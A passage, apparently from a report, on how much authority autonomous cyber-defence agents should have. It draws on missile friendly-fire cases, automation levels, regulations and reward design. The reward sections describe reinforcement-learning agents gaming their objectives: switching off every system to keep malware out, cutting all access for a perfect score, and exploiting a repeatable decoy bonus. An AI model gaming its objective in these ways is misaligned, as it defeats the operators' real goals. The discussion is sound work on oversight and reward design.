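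Patriot destroyed two friendly aircraft in a month of 41,000 sorties, or about one per 20,000 sorties. Those two losses came from only 11 Patriot engagements, a rate of 18%. The rates differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, gives 25% because it adds an incident in which Patriot did not fire, but its radar locked on to a US F-16 and the pilot fired at the battery. Pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often.

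The Defense Science Board blamed three shortfalls. IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The air defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft, and the board wanted operators to have more control.

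### What Hawley found about the crews

Hawley led the Army's follow-up work on the crews and came to doubt that more control alone would help much. The general who prompted that work had asked how to keep people vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answers that people are very bad at this and that it is unrealistic to expect otherwise. In that last minute, a crew has to work out what is happening in the sky before it can judge whether the software is right.

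The Army had made the job harder after 1991 by reducing the experience and training of Patriot crews. Training focused on certifying people for the duty roster, largely through what the Army's own board criticised as "rote drills", and operators then moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley argues that such a crew can handle the situations in its drills but few others, and that the software it is supposed to supervise has the same weakness. He calls Patriot with an inadequately trained crew a "de facto fully automated system".

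Hawley is an insider describing a disaster he says he predicted, so his account warrants some caution. However, the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board separately reported that crews had learned to trust the system.

The Army later added oversight of launch decisions and taught trainees to question the software's classifications. As of 2017, Hawley still saw similar errors in tests whenever events departed from the script.

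Commanders, meanwhile, had lost trust in Patriot. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get approval, so Hawley says the order in effect removed Patriot from combat. Luckily, no more missiles came. He also warns that operators who trust the automation too little could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack.

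### Iran Air Flight 655

The Patriot crews acted on wrong information. In the best-known case from the US Navy, much of the information was right.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner appeared on its radar. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that tracks and classifies aircraft and matches weapons to them. Radar operators mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the airliner appeared, and two missiles killed all 290 people on board.

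The official investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. The airliner was climbing after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Investigators mainly blamed human error under stress, including the crew's tendency to see the attack they expected. *Machine Failing* describes later work that puts more of the blame on the displays, which showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. Controllers had to work that out during a battle by comparing readings taken at different times, in their heads or on a scratch pad. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had served on ships with earlier versions of the system. In the 1970s, he had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator of rising or falling altitude.

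Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number without alerting anyone, and assigned the old number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked for data on the old number would have received correct data about the Navy aircraft. Or someone may have mistaken the shrinking distance to the airliner for a falling altitude. In all three cases, checking the accuracy of the system's data would have revealed very few errors.

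### Friendly fire since 2024

On the night of 21 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, had been attacking the ships with drones and missiles, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile reached it. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

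The main facts are well established because the Navy has published its investigation, although many of the conclusions are blacked out. The cruiser's IFF had been failing on and off during the deployment, but the people on watch did not know it was not working. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that Link 16, the network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group.

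Someone then said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The investigation found that the commanding officer's decision to shoot was wrong given the information he had, that he had lost track of the situation, and that his team could not help him recover. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025) cites a "lack of forceful backup", meaning that nobody challenged the mistake strongly enough. The IFF problem also affected other ships, and TWZ reports that the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis.

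Two cases from 2026 are much less certain. On 2 March, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests ground-launched missiles. Unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suspect that a Kuwaiti fighter shot the jets down. If they are right, the case is poor evidence about automated defences. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still lists the losses as friendly fire without explaining how they happened.

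The other case is only a day old. On 5 December, Raw Story's *US fighter jet crash takes humiliating turn* (2026) relayed a magazine's report that friendly fire had probably brought down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot survived. Early findings like these often change, as they did in the Kuwaiti case.

### When a person can catch the mistake

In all four of the well-documented shootdowns, someone could have prevented the launch but lacked a particular piece of information.

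| Aircraft | What the crew believed | What might have prevented the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | A fighter was descending towards the ship | A display of whether the aircraft was climbing |
| Tornado, 2003 | A missile was homing in on the battery | A link to headquarters, or a short wait |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Readying the launchers would not fire them | Knowing that the batteries were in automatic mode |
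| Super Hornet, 2024 | All friendly aircraft had landed | Knowing that IFF was not working |

Another approver with the same screen and beliefs would probably have changed little. A person can catch the software's mistake if they have information the software lacks and time to use it.

The crews of Patriot and the two cruisers did not find it easy to tell objects apart in the air, which also casts doubt on a common view that automation is safer there than on the ground. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, opposes autonomous weapons in close ground combat but allows that they may work in the air, because the uncluttered sky makes objects easy to tell apart.

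This record is biased because investigators write reports about aircraft that crews shot down but seldom about launches that crews wisely stopped. The cases therefore cannot show how often people prevent errors, and they do not justify removing the operator.

### What carries over to cyber defence

Network defenders face almost the same problem of unclear identification. The Tornado's silence made it look hostile, and a backup server that someone forgot to add to the approved list looks hostile for the same reason. Cyber defence may be harder, since an intruder with a stolen password can also look friendly. The time pressure is similar, and waiting for more evidence has the same benefit and risk.

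The problem of rare failures also applies to reinforcement learning agents. If an agent makes a disastrous error once in 20,000 actions, a month without one is very little evidence that it is safe. To be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than that, a unit would need to see about 60,000 consecutive actions without such an error, and those actions would have to resemble the ones the agent will take later.

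The F/A-18 case has a plausible cyber equivalent. Suppose the depot's staff pause an agent by withdrawing its administrator password but leave it in automatic mode. The agent keeps choosing actions, which queue up. When a colleague restores the password for an unrelated reason, the agent carries out the queued actions and isolates a dozen servers.

The biggest difference from missile defence is that an operator can undo many cyber actions, whereas a crew cannot undo a missile strike on an airliner. If the agent wrongly cuts off the file server, the analyst can reconnect it, so it can make sense to let the agent act first and check afterwards. But some cyber actions can't be reversed. For example, restoring a server can destroy recent work.

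These weapons also followed rules that people had written. The RAF's board could read Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, see that they were too broad and say how to tighten them. To correct an RL agent, engineers would have to retrain the policy, then check that they had not made it worse at something else. Written rules did not help the tactical director, though, because the people who understood them were not giving the orders that night.

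Finally, Patriot fired at only 11 targets in the campaign, so its crews had little experience from which to learn when it went wrong. A cyber agent may take that many minor actions in an hour. If operators find out which were mistakes, they can learn a lot about the agent before it faces a serious attack.

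## Decide which actions the agent may take alone

A Patriot battery ran in either automatic or semi-automatic mode. Network defenders can be more selective, because blocking a connection and wiping a server are separate actions, and an agent can have permission for one without the other. The agent's authority is the set of actions it may take without asking, along with any conditions attached. An organisation should settle that authority before an attack, in four steps:

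1. List every action the agent can take.
2. Rate each one by how easily people can undo it, how much harm it does if mistaken, and how much harm follows if it comes late.
3. Decide whether the agent may take it alone, must announce it first, or must ask.
4. Write down what would expand that permission and what would end it.

The list of actions takes longer to write than one might expect. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) compared the actions in several training simulators with OpenC2, a standard vocabulary of commands for security tools, and found that the simulators offered only a small fraction of the possible types of action. A single OpenC2 command can also apply to very different targets. "Contain", for example, may apply to a file, a process or a whole machine. The depot therefore needs separate entries for isolating an office laptop and isolating the file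 server. It also needs entries for reversing an action. An agent that may cut traffic between two parts of the network should not automatically be allowed to reopen it, since doing so too early lets the intruder through.

### Levels of automation

Engineers often describe authority as a level on a scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed the best-known one in 1978, while studying remotely operated undersea vehicles. In its usual modern form it has ten levels:

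| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
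| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

At level 5 the operator is in the loop. At level 6 the operator is on the loop and has a veto window, the time available to stop an announced action before the agent carries it out. Patriot's automatic mode was close to level 6. At level 7 the operator finds out about an action after the agent has taken it, which may be adequate if the action takes seconds to undo.

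Giving the whole agent one level is a problem because a "level 7" agent might be collecting logs or wiping servers. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed part of this problem in 2000 by giving a separate level to each of the four stages of work, from gathering information to carrying out an action. The depot's agent could then sort alerts alone but only recommend a response. Parasuraman and his colleagues advised designers to consider first how each choice would affect the operator's workload, awareness and skills, and then how reliable the automation was and how harmful its mistakes would be.

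Four levels still hide differences between actions at the same stage. Isolating a laptop and isolating a mission server both count as carrying out an action, but an organisation should treat them differently. In 2012 a Defense Science Board task force went further and advised the Pentagon to stop designing around levels of autonomy, partly because they focused attention on the computer rather than on how it and its operator work together. The levels are still a convenient shorthand for the permission given for a single action, and the depot should use them that way.

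### Rating each action

Lohn and colleagues, from CETaS at the Alan Turing Institute in London and CSET at Georgetown University in Washington, interviewed 23 experts from government, industry, academia and international law between November 2022 and January 2023. They point out that an agent loses its speed advantage if it must wait for approval at every step, but that human defenders rarely have complete freedom to act either. A junior analyst, for example, might also have to ask before wiping a computer.

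Lohn and colleagues propose that an agent's autonomy should depend on how complex the action is and how much damage an error would do. They want governments to set capability and trustworthiness thresholds for each level of autonomy, much as the car industry has levels for self-driving vehicles. The proposal rests on expert judgement, and they did not test whether it leads to better decisions. They found that nobody had yet deployed the technology operationally.

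The scheme should consider how much damage an error would do. Complexity is a weaker guide. For example, restoring a server may take a single command and destroy a day's work, while an intricate search through the logs of 200 machines harms nobody. Complexity matters mostly because it makes mistakes more likely and harder to spot. The scheme should also consider whether the action can be undone and how much harm a delay would do, since complexity captures neither.

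How easily an action can be undone depends on people noticing the problem as well as on software. Reconnecting a laptop takes a minute once its owner phones the help desk. But if the agent blocks a connection that carries a weekly backup, nobody may notice until they need the backup. Engineers can make some actions easier to undo, for example by having every block expire after half an hour unless someone renews it, or by copying a server's disk before restoring it.

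A delayed response can be disastrous, though in some attacks it does almost no harm. On the eve of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, attackers used HermeticWiper, malware that deletes the software a computer needs to start. Engineers analysed it and published its signatures within hours, but it was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month later. Other attacks leave more time to respond, since large files take a while to copy out of a network and even an automated intruder may move slowly to avoid detection. Lohn and colleagues add that defenders can sometimes slow the network down so that people can keep up.

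For the depot, the ratings might come out like this:

| Action | Undoing it | Harm if mistaken | Harm if delayed | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block one connection | Seconds, and it expires anyway | One program stops working | Intruder keeps remote control | Acts alone, then reports |
| Isolate an office laptop | Minutes | One person stops work | Intruder reaches other machines | Acts alone while an analyst is on duty, up to three an hour |
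| Isolate the file server | Minutes | Everyone loses access to files | Intruder copies or encrypts the files | Announces it, then allows two minutes for a veto |
| Restore the file server | Recent work may be gone for good | Lost orders and records | Small, if the server is already isolated | Asks first |
| Reopen traffic between zones | Easy to close again, but an intruder may already be through | Attack spreads | Staff wait | Asks first |

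The two server entries depend on each other. Once the agent has isolated the server, an intruder can do little more with it, so the analyst can take an hour to decide whether to restore it. A quick, reversible action often gives people time to consider an irreversible one.

### When acting alone costs less than asking

Words like "small" do not settle the borderline cases, but a short calculation can help. Suppose an alert is true with probability p. If the agent acts at once and the alert is false, the needless action costs D. If the agent waits for a person and the alert is true, the delay costs L. The expected cost is (1 − p)D for acting alone and pL for waiting, so acting alone is cheaper when

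p > D / (D + L)

The harm from waiting and the harm from needless isolation can be measured in any unit, such as hours of lost work, as long as it is the same for both. Suppose waiting for a person loses 18 hours of work if there is an intruder. Needlessly isolating a laptop loses 2 hours, so the agent should isolate it alone when p, the probability of an intruder, is above 2/20, or 0.10. Needlessly isolating a mission server loses 50 hours, which raises the threshold to 50/68, or about 0.74. If the chance of an intruder is 40%, the agent should isolate the laptop immediately and ask about the server.

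The formula assumes that the person, once asked, always decides correctly, but Skitka's students followed about two-thirds of their aid's wrong instructions. Suppose the analyst approves 30% of needless server isolations and refuses 10% of necessary ones, and that each wrong refusal leads to another 100 hours of damage. The expected loss from waiting becomes 28p + 15(1 − p), and the threshold for the server falls from 0.74 to about 0.56. A less accurate reviewer therefore strengthens the case for letting the agent act alone, but also the case for giving the reviewer better information, which may be the easier remedy.

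To estimate p, the organisation needs a record of how often similar alerts have turned out to be real. The agent's policy doesn't provide this estimate. If the policy assigns 0.6 to removing a process, that is the probability that the agent chooses that action, and the probability that the process is malicious could be quite different. The share of alerts that are real can be very low. In the earlier example of a detector looking for rare attacks, it was about 8%, which is below even the laptop's threshold. A short record also leaves p very uncertain. If 8 of the last 10 similar alerts were real, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

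L depends on how quickly someone answers. If the 18 hours of damage build up steadily over an hour's wait, an analyst who replies in five minutes reduces L to 1.5, which raises the thresholds to 0.57 for the laptop and 0.97 for the server. A well-staffed day shift can therefore make more of the decisions itself than one analyst at night, as long as its analysts can keep up with the requests.

The calculation also treats each action as separate. Isolating forty laptops because of one faulty sensor does far more than forty times the harm of isolating one, since at some point the depot stops dispatching supplies. That is why there is a cap of three an hour. The value of p also changes if the attacker knows the rules. Lohn and colleagues warn that a skilled attacker can manipulate an AI system's inputs to make it reach a wrong decision that the attacker has chosen. An intruder who learns which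 alert makes the agent isolate the file server could forge that alert and make the depot's own defences take the server offline.

### VIRA, an agent for first aid

ARCD's researchers tried an RL agent, the Virtual Incident Response Analyst (VIRA), on a physical test bed. VIRA offers non-expert operators what its developers call "cyber first aid".

The published results cover the remote-control channel and network scan described earlier, and a third stage in which the attacker tried to guess passwords for remote login. VIRA again blocked only the destination, protocol and port in use. None of its responses wiped or restored anything, so a person could have lifted every block afterwards.

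At two of the stages, VIRA dismissed an alert and then blocked the attack. The researchers judged the full sequence suitable, but a non-expert supervising the agent live might have seen it dismiss a genuine warning and stepped in at the wrong moment.

Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* reports that the consultancy and its partner Exalens later put the first aid agent on a drone system belonging to the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Initial field trials showed that the integration was successful, and further testing was due in January 2025. This matters because it means the agent's responses can work on equipment in the field, but it reveals little about how well the agent chooses them.

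An agent like VIRA needs rules of engagement that suit its operator. An operator who can't tell a network scan from a backup can't estimate p well, so asking them to approve each block adds delay without much scrutiny. But they may know D very well. A drone operator knows whether the aircraft is landing and whether troops are relying on its video. Sensible rules would build in that knowledge in advance. For example, the operator could forbid the agent to interfere with the control link while the drone is in the air, and let it block other connections for ten minutes at a time.

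### When authority expands or lapses

A permission can outlast the conditions that justified it, as Patriot's automatic mode did between 1991 and 2003. Nobody needs to make a bad decision for this to happen. It is enough that nobody is responsible for reconsidering an old one. Each permission should therefore have an expiry date and an owner, along with conditions that end it sooner:

- Engineers retrain the agent, since a new policy may behave differently even if its name and screen are the same.
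- The network changes substantially, for example when the depot connects to a new contractor.
- A sensor that the agent depends on fails.
- The agent reaches its cap, or makes more needless interventions than the organisation agreed to accept.

When a permission lapses, the software should also discard any queued actions, so that restoring the agent's access later does not set them off.

The agent's autonomy over an action should expand based on how well it has handled that action in the conditions where it will use it. Ten thousand good decisions about blocking connections don't show that the agent will restore a server at the right time. The agent would usually start by asking for approval, then move to acting unless an operator vetoes the action within a set time, and finally act alone. Operators would test it before each step.

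An emergency may call for giving the agent wider authority at short notice. Lohn and colleagues suggest that thresholds could vary with the threat, as they do under DEFCON, the US military's scale of alert. For the depot, that means deciding beforehand who may declare an emergency, which permissions change and when they change back. The hardest case is a ship or remote base that loses contact with its analysts. L rises because nobody can answer the agent, but nobody can correct its mistakes either, and an attacker may be able to cut the link on purpose. The least bad answer seems to be to let the agent take only temporary, reversible actions until contact returns.

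### What current rules require

The best-known US rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the department first issued in November 2012 and last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve every shot, though people often read it that way. It also waives its usual senior review for some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

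The directive also excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it does not cover an agent that isolates a server, however serious the consequences. Commanders have to look to other rules on who may change a military network.

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and complained that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Anyone writing an agent's permissions should check whether a new version has changed the cyber exemption.

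*Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the directive should extend further into software and cover any military agent whose actions can lead to killing or destruction. The proposal is meant for targeting software and would not cover most network defenders, but it might cover an agent that can shut down a warship's cooling system.

American targeting doctrine is also moving towards more autonomy. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a revision approved in April describes a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor it. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing current practice, so both statements can be true.

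Britain's main rulebook, the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, is broader. Issued in November 2024, it applies to AI across defence, including cyber agents. It explains how to apply the ministry's five ethical principles, which are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. It also requires clear responsibility for each system throughout its life. It does not list the actions an agent may take alone, so a team would still have to produce and defend its own list.

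The European Union's AI Act has the most specific provision on human oversight. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Article 2 exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but a company that sells the same agent to an army and a power station can't rely on that exemption for the power station. The civilian version may still fall outside the high-risk category, because the Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from its definition of safety components in critical infrastructure. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, so suppliers need to check which date now applies.

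### The US Army's exercise and its aftermath

The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a half-day Pentagon event on 27 April that addressed the question of authority. Senior executives from 14 technology companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike, attended. In the scenario, an adversary in a future Indo-Pacific crisis used AI to attack Army networks continuously, adapting faster than human defenders could respond.

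Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes the wargame as a seminar in which each executive suggested how to handle the attack and then took questions. No agent defended anything, so the exercise provides no evidence that more autonomy would have worked. Several of the companies also sell the kind of tool under discussion. The exercise did lead the Army to ask how much risk it would accept. Brandon Pugh, principal cyber advisor to the Army Secretary, wondered whether human involvement should vary with the situation, since the Army might tolerate more risk in a war than in peacetime. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, head of Army Cyber Command, left with 19 points to work on, none of them a product. The most important was to draw up a "risk acceptance continuum" for agents.

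A continuum is attractive because the threshold for acting falls as the loss from waiting grows. If war raises that loss from 18 to 150, the threshold for isolating the mission server drops from 0.74 to 0.25. But the server probably matters more in a war too. If the loss from isolating it needlessly rises to 400, the threshold returns to 0.73. A continuum based only on the threat would therefore give the agent far too much freedom with the systems the Army needs most.

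By October the Army had supervised agents working on its own networks. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that a task force formed in April was building agents to fill all the roles in a cyber protection team. Eubank said that all the agents' work still had a human in the loop, and that people checked it daily and retrained the agents where necessary. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) adds that a governance board within the command decides, task by task, whether an agent may work unsupervised. This is close to the procedure recommended here, although the public accounts do not include the board's criteria.

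The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports that Project Griffin, a programme to buy agents that respond to threats on Army networks rather than only detect them, drew 108 submissions in a week. Two awards were due on 16 October. Pugh said that the Army's existing monitoring platform detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90%. If that is the share of attacks it catches, we still can't tell how many of its alarms are false, which matters when an agent acts on them. The Army was still working out which responses to allow. For Eubank, the question was "are we as humans ready to let the agent actually take action?"

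### The dispute over acting without approval

Eubank and Pugh argue for letting agents act alone mainly because of speed. Eubank calls it unrealistic to tell people to patch faster when agents can find and attack weaknesses before anyone fixes them. Pugh adds that attackers will use AI whatever rules defenders adopt. The speed argument is persuasive for attacks that finish within minutes, but less so where defenders can quickly and harmlessly slow the attack to give themselves time to think. The experiments on human-AI teams offer some further support for autonomy, since asking a person to approve a better decision-maker's choices can make the result worse.

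Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), researchers at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point writing in a personal capacity, are more cautious. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, they argue that defensive agents face harder technical barriers than offensive ones. An attacker's agent is useful if it does one narrow task well, while a defender's has to run continuously on a complicated network that keeps changing. A wrong action may disrupt friendly systems or open a gap for the enemy, and a deep RL policy gives the operator little help in working out why the agent took it. Many RL agents also have a fixed set of actions, so adding a new response means changing the agent's design and retraining it.

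They do not conclude that a person must approve every action. They cite research suggesting that AI can sometimes respect the principles of the law of armed conflict without a person in the loop, and note that agents might avoid errors people make under stress. They worry more about a circular problem, in which organisations won't deploy agents they don't trust but can get the experience needed for good rules only by deploying them.

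Operators can gather evidence about an agent by first letting it take only reversible actions alone. An agent that blocks single connections can make thousands of decisions in a few weeks, and most of its mistakes will delay somebody by only a few minutes. Operators can use that record to decide whether to let it act alone on laptops too. However, the record will mostly cover small actions on ordinary days. It will contain very little evidence about drastic actions during a major attack, when the pressure to let the agent act alone will be greatest. For an action such as restoring a mission server, an organisation will have to rely heavily on exercises, and the agent should ask for approval until those exercises go well.

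## Involve operators in setting the agent's goals and limits

An agent allowed to isolate three laptops an hour still has to choose which three, and it chooses based on what its training rewarded. Engineers usually write the reward, but operators know how an outage harms the mission. If engineers leave operators out, the agent may learn to pursue a goal that nobody at the depot has.

### How an agent can score well and behave badly

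In an example from Lohn and colleagues, engineers tell an agent to keep malware off all systems, and the agent switches all the systems off. This meets the goal, since no malware runs on a computer without power. *Training Automated Defense Strategies Using Graph-based Cyber Attack Simulations* (2023) describes the same problem in a simulator where an attacker tries to capture valuable assets. A defender rewarded only for protecting those assets could immediately shut off access to the entire system and get a perfect score. To prevent this, the researchers penalized the defender for each defensive measure it used as well as for each asset it lost.

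Someone has to decide how heavily to penalize the agent for each defensive measure. If the penalty for isolating a server is too small, the agent will do it at the first odd alert, and if it is too large, the agent will leave an intruder alone. Engineers can't work out the right penalty from the network's logs because it depends on what people use the server for.

A score can also change when the defence has not, so an operator comparing scores could easily mistake the effect of a scoring rule for a difference in defence. In CAGE 4, the simulator ignores any command sent to an agent that is still busy with its previous one, but it deducts a point if the ignored command was a Restore. Two publicly released defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, include a check that avoids sending such commands. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* reports that with this check switched off, H-MARL Expert carried out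 exactly the same actions but lost another 146 points per game, more than doubling its loss. Deductions for Restore also make up 41% of KEEP's loss under the standard settings, and the reward tables in the benchmark's documentation don't mention them.

A related problem occurred in the ARCD programme, where some agents' average reward rose during training although they were not learning to complete their task. Frazer-Nash reports that a tool from the company Decision Lab could identify these agents.

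### The CAGE 2 reward, term by term

CAGE 2, an earlier challenge in the series, asks one agent to defend the small network of a factory. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, give the reward at each step as

R = −0.1(H − 1) − S − B − 10I

- H is the number of ordinary machines on which the attacker has root access, meaning full control. The formula subtracts 1 because the attacker starts with one machine that the defender can't take back.
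- S is the number of servers on which the attacker has root access.
- B is 1 if the defender restores a machine during the step, and 0 otherwise.
- I is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server, which the factory depends on, and 0 otherwise.

The best possible reward is 0. If the attacker has root access to three ordinary machines and one server, and the defender restores a machine, the reward is −0.2 − 1 − 1 = −2.2. If the attacker also disrupts the operational server, the reward falls to −12.2.

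The defender receives the same penalty for restoring a machine as for leaving a server under the attacker's control for one step, or an ordinary machine for ten. Stealing data carries no separate penalty, so the defender's penalty is the same whether the attacker copies every file on a server or none.

*SoK* (2026), a review of pitfalls in this kind of research, lists the penalties in MiniCAGE, a faster version of the same challenge. The penalty for a compromised ordinary machine is 0.1, whether it is in the operational part of the network or belongs to an office user. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, object to these equal penalties because an attacker on the operational machine has fewer steps left to reach the operational server. They also point out that root access to that server carries the same penalty as root access to a less important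 one, although it puts the attacker much closer to disrupting the factory.

Penalties in other simulators are equally debatable. Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator, originally deducted 10 points for isolating a machine and 1 for restoring it. Bates and colleagues found no clear justification for these figures. At the depot, the penalties would be closer to the reverse, because restoring the file server is the more drastic step.

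Operators can check penalties like these without knowing machine learning. Engineers describe several imaginary nights, operators rank them from best to worst, and engineers calculate the reward for each. The CAGE 2 formula deducts 10 points for a night when the attacker controls four extra office machines for 25 steps, and the same for a night when the agent restores ten machines. If the depot's staff think one night is far worse, the engineers should change the penalties before training the agent.

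### Why a longer list of penalties may not help

The natural response to a faulty reward is to add more terms. Bates and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute tested whether detailed rewards produce better defenders. A dense reward, such as the CAGE 2 formula, gives the agent penalties or incentives at almost every step. A sparse reward gives it a signal only in a few situations, for example one point whenever no machine is compromised.

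The researchers trained 25 agents for each combination of reward and network, and tested each agent over 1,000 games of 100 steps. Scores from different rewards aren't comparable, so they counted compromised machines instead. Their count included machines that the attacker took and the defender recovered within a single step, which the usual score omits.

In Yawning Titan, on networks of 2 to 50 machines, agents trained with dense rewards had just over six machines compromised on average. Agents that earned a point only when no machine was compromised averaged 2.7, and adding a penalty for losing every machine reduced this to 2.0. Agents trained with only that penalty did badly, averaging 10.3. As they improve, they rarely incur the penalty, so they have little left to learn from.

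In MiniCAGE the gap was much smaller, at 1.29 compromised machines with the sparse positive reward and 1.41 with the standard one. The agents behaved very differently, though:

| Average per 100-step game in MiniCAGE | Sparse positive reward | Standard CAGE 2 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Restorations of office users' machines | 62.9 | 16.3 |
| Restorations of enterprise machines | 3.0 | 57.4 |
| Restorations of the operational server | 0.4 | 11.9 |
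| Count of attacker's privileged access to enterprise machines | 1.3 | 21.8 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 0.03 |

The sparsely rewarded agents mostly confined the attacker to office machines. The standard agents let it into the enterprise network and then repeatedly restored machines there. Bates and colleagues suspect that the penalty for restoring caused this. An agent loses 1 point for restoring a machine but only 0.1 per step for leaving an office machine compromised, which may discourage it from cleaning the machine early.

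They consider the sparse agents better aligned with what defenders want, but the last row of the table gives some reason for doubt. The sparse agents suffered about nine times as many disruptions of the operational server as the standard agents. In the worst 5% of results, they also had more compromised machines (3.1 against 2.0). The researchers think more tuning might fix this, and they call it untenable for a real defender to keep an attacker stuck close to its target. A commander who cares about one server above all else might still choose the standard agent, and engineers shouldn't make that choice for them.

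Bates and colleagues also report that sparse-reward agents use restoration sparingly even though it carries no penalty. But they are sparing only compared with the standard agents, restoring a machine in 66 of every 100 steps rather than 86. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker always moved first, the sparse-reward agents restored a machine at every step, and no depot could work with restorations that frequent. Sparse rewards also succeed partly because each game starts with the network clean or nearly clean, so the agent receives the reward early, and because the simulator has an exact record of which machines are compromised.

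The results favour starting with a short statement of what operators want, then watching the agent and adding a penalty or prohibition for any unacceptable behaviour.

### Writing the goal with defenders

Frazer-Nash reports that in ARCD, BT was working with military defensive cyber teams to develop rewards for the whole network that better reflect real-world effects. BT was also developing a score for the network's health. This work was still in progress in early 2025, so it indicates that engineers and defenders can write rewards together, but not that the resulting agents are better.

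At the depot, a mission-level reward might count the orders that staff dispatch instead of the number of infected machines. That is much closer to what the commander cares about, but it is harder to learn from, because a late order may result from something the agent did six hours earlier or from a lorry breaking down. A sensible compromise is to train agents on technical measures and use the mission measure to compare the finished agents. Another ARCD project made a similar comparison between an agent trained on a cyber score and one trained on a "real-world" score. In its scenario, the agent protected a network while a player acting as a radar operator deployed air defences.

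Operators may find it easier to choose between the behaviours of trained agents than between reward values. Roke, another ARCD contractor, trained collections of policies in CAGE 2 that struck different balances between security and keeping services running. It then began work on selecting a policy according to the mission's priorities. An operator could watch three of these policies handle the same attack and pick one without seeing a reward formula.

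Engineers can also ask a language model to draft the rewards. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) uses this method to produce defenders with different styles. Its baseline defender loses 20 points for placing a decoy, while one of its "proactive" defenders earns 20 points for placing one and loses 10 for removing it. Going by these one-time rewards and penalties alone, the proactive agent could repeatedly place and remove a decoy, gaining 10 points each time, unless the simulator prevented it. Someone glancing at the reward values could easily miss this loophole.

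There is a standard way to avoid such loops. Engineers give every state of the network a value, Φ, and pay the agent a bonus only for the change:

bonus = γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

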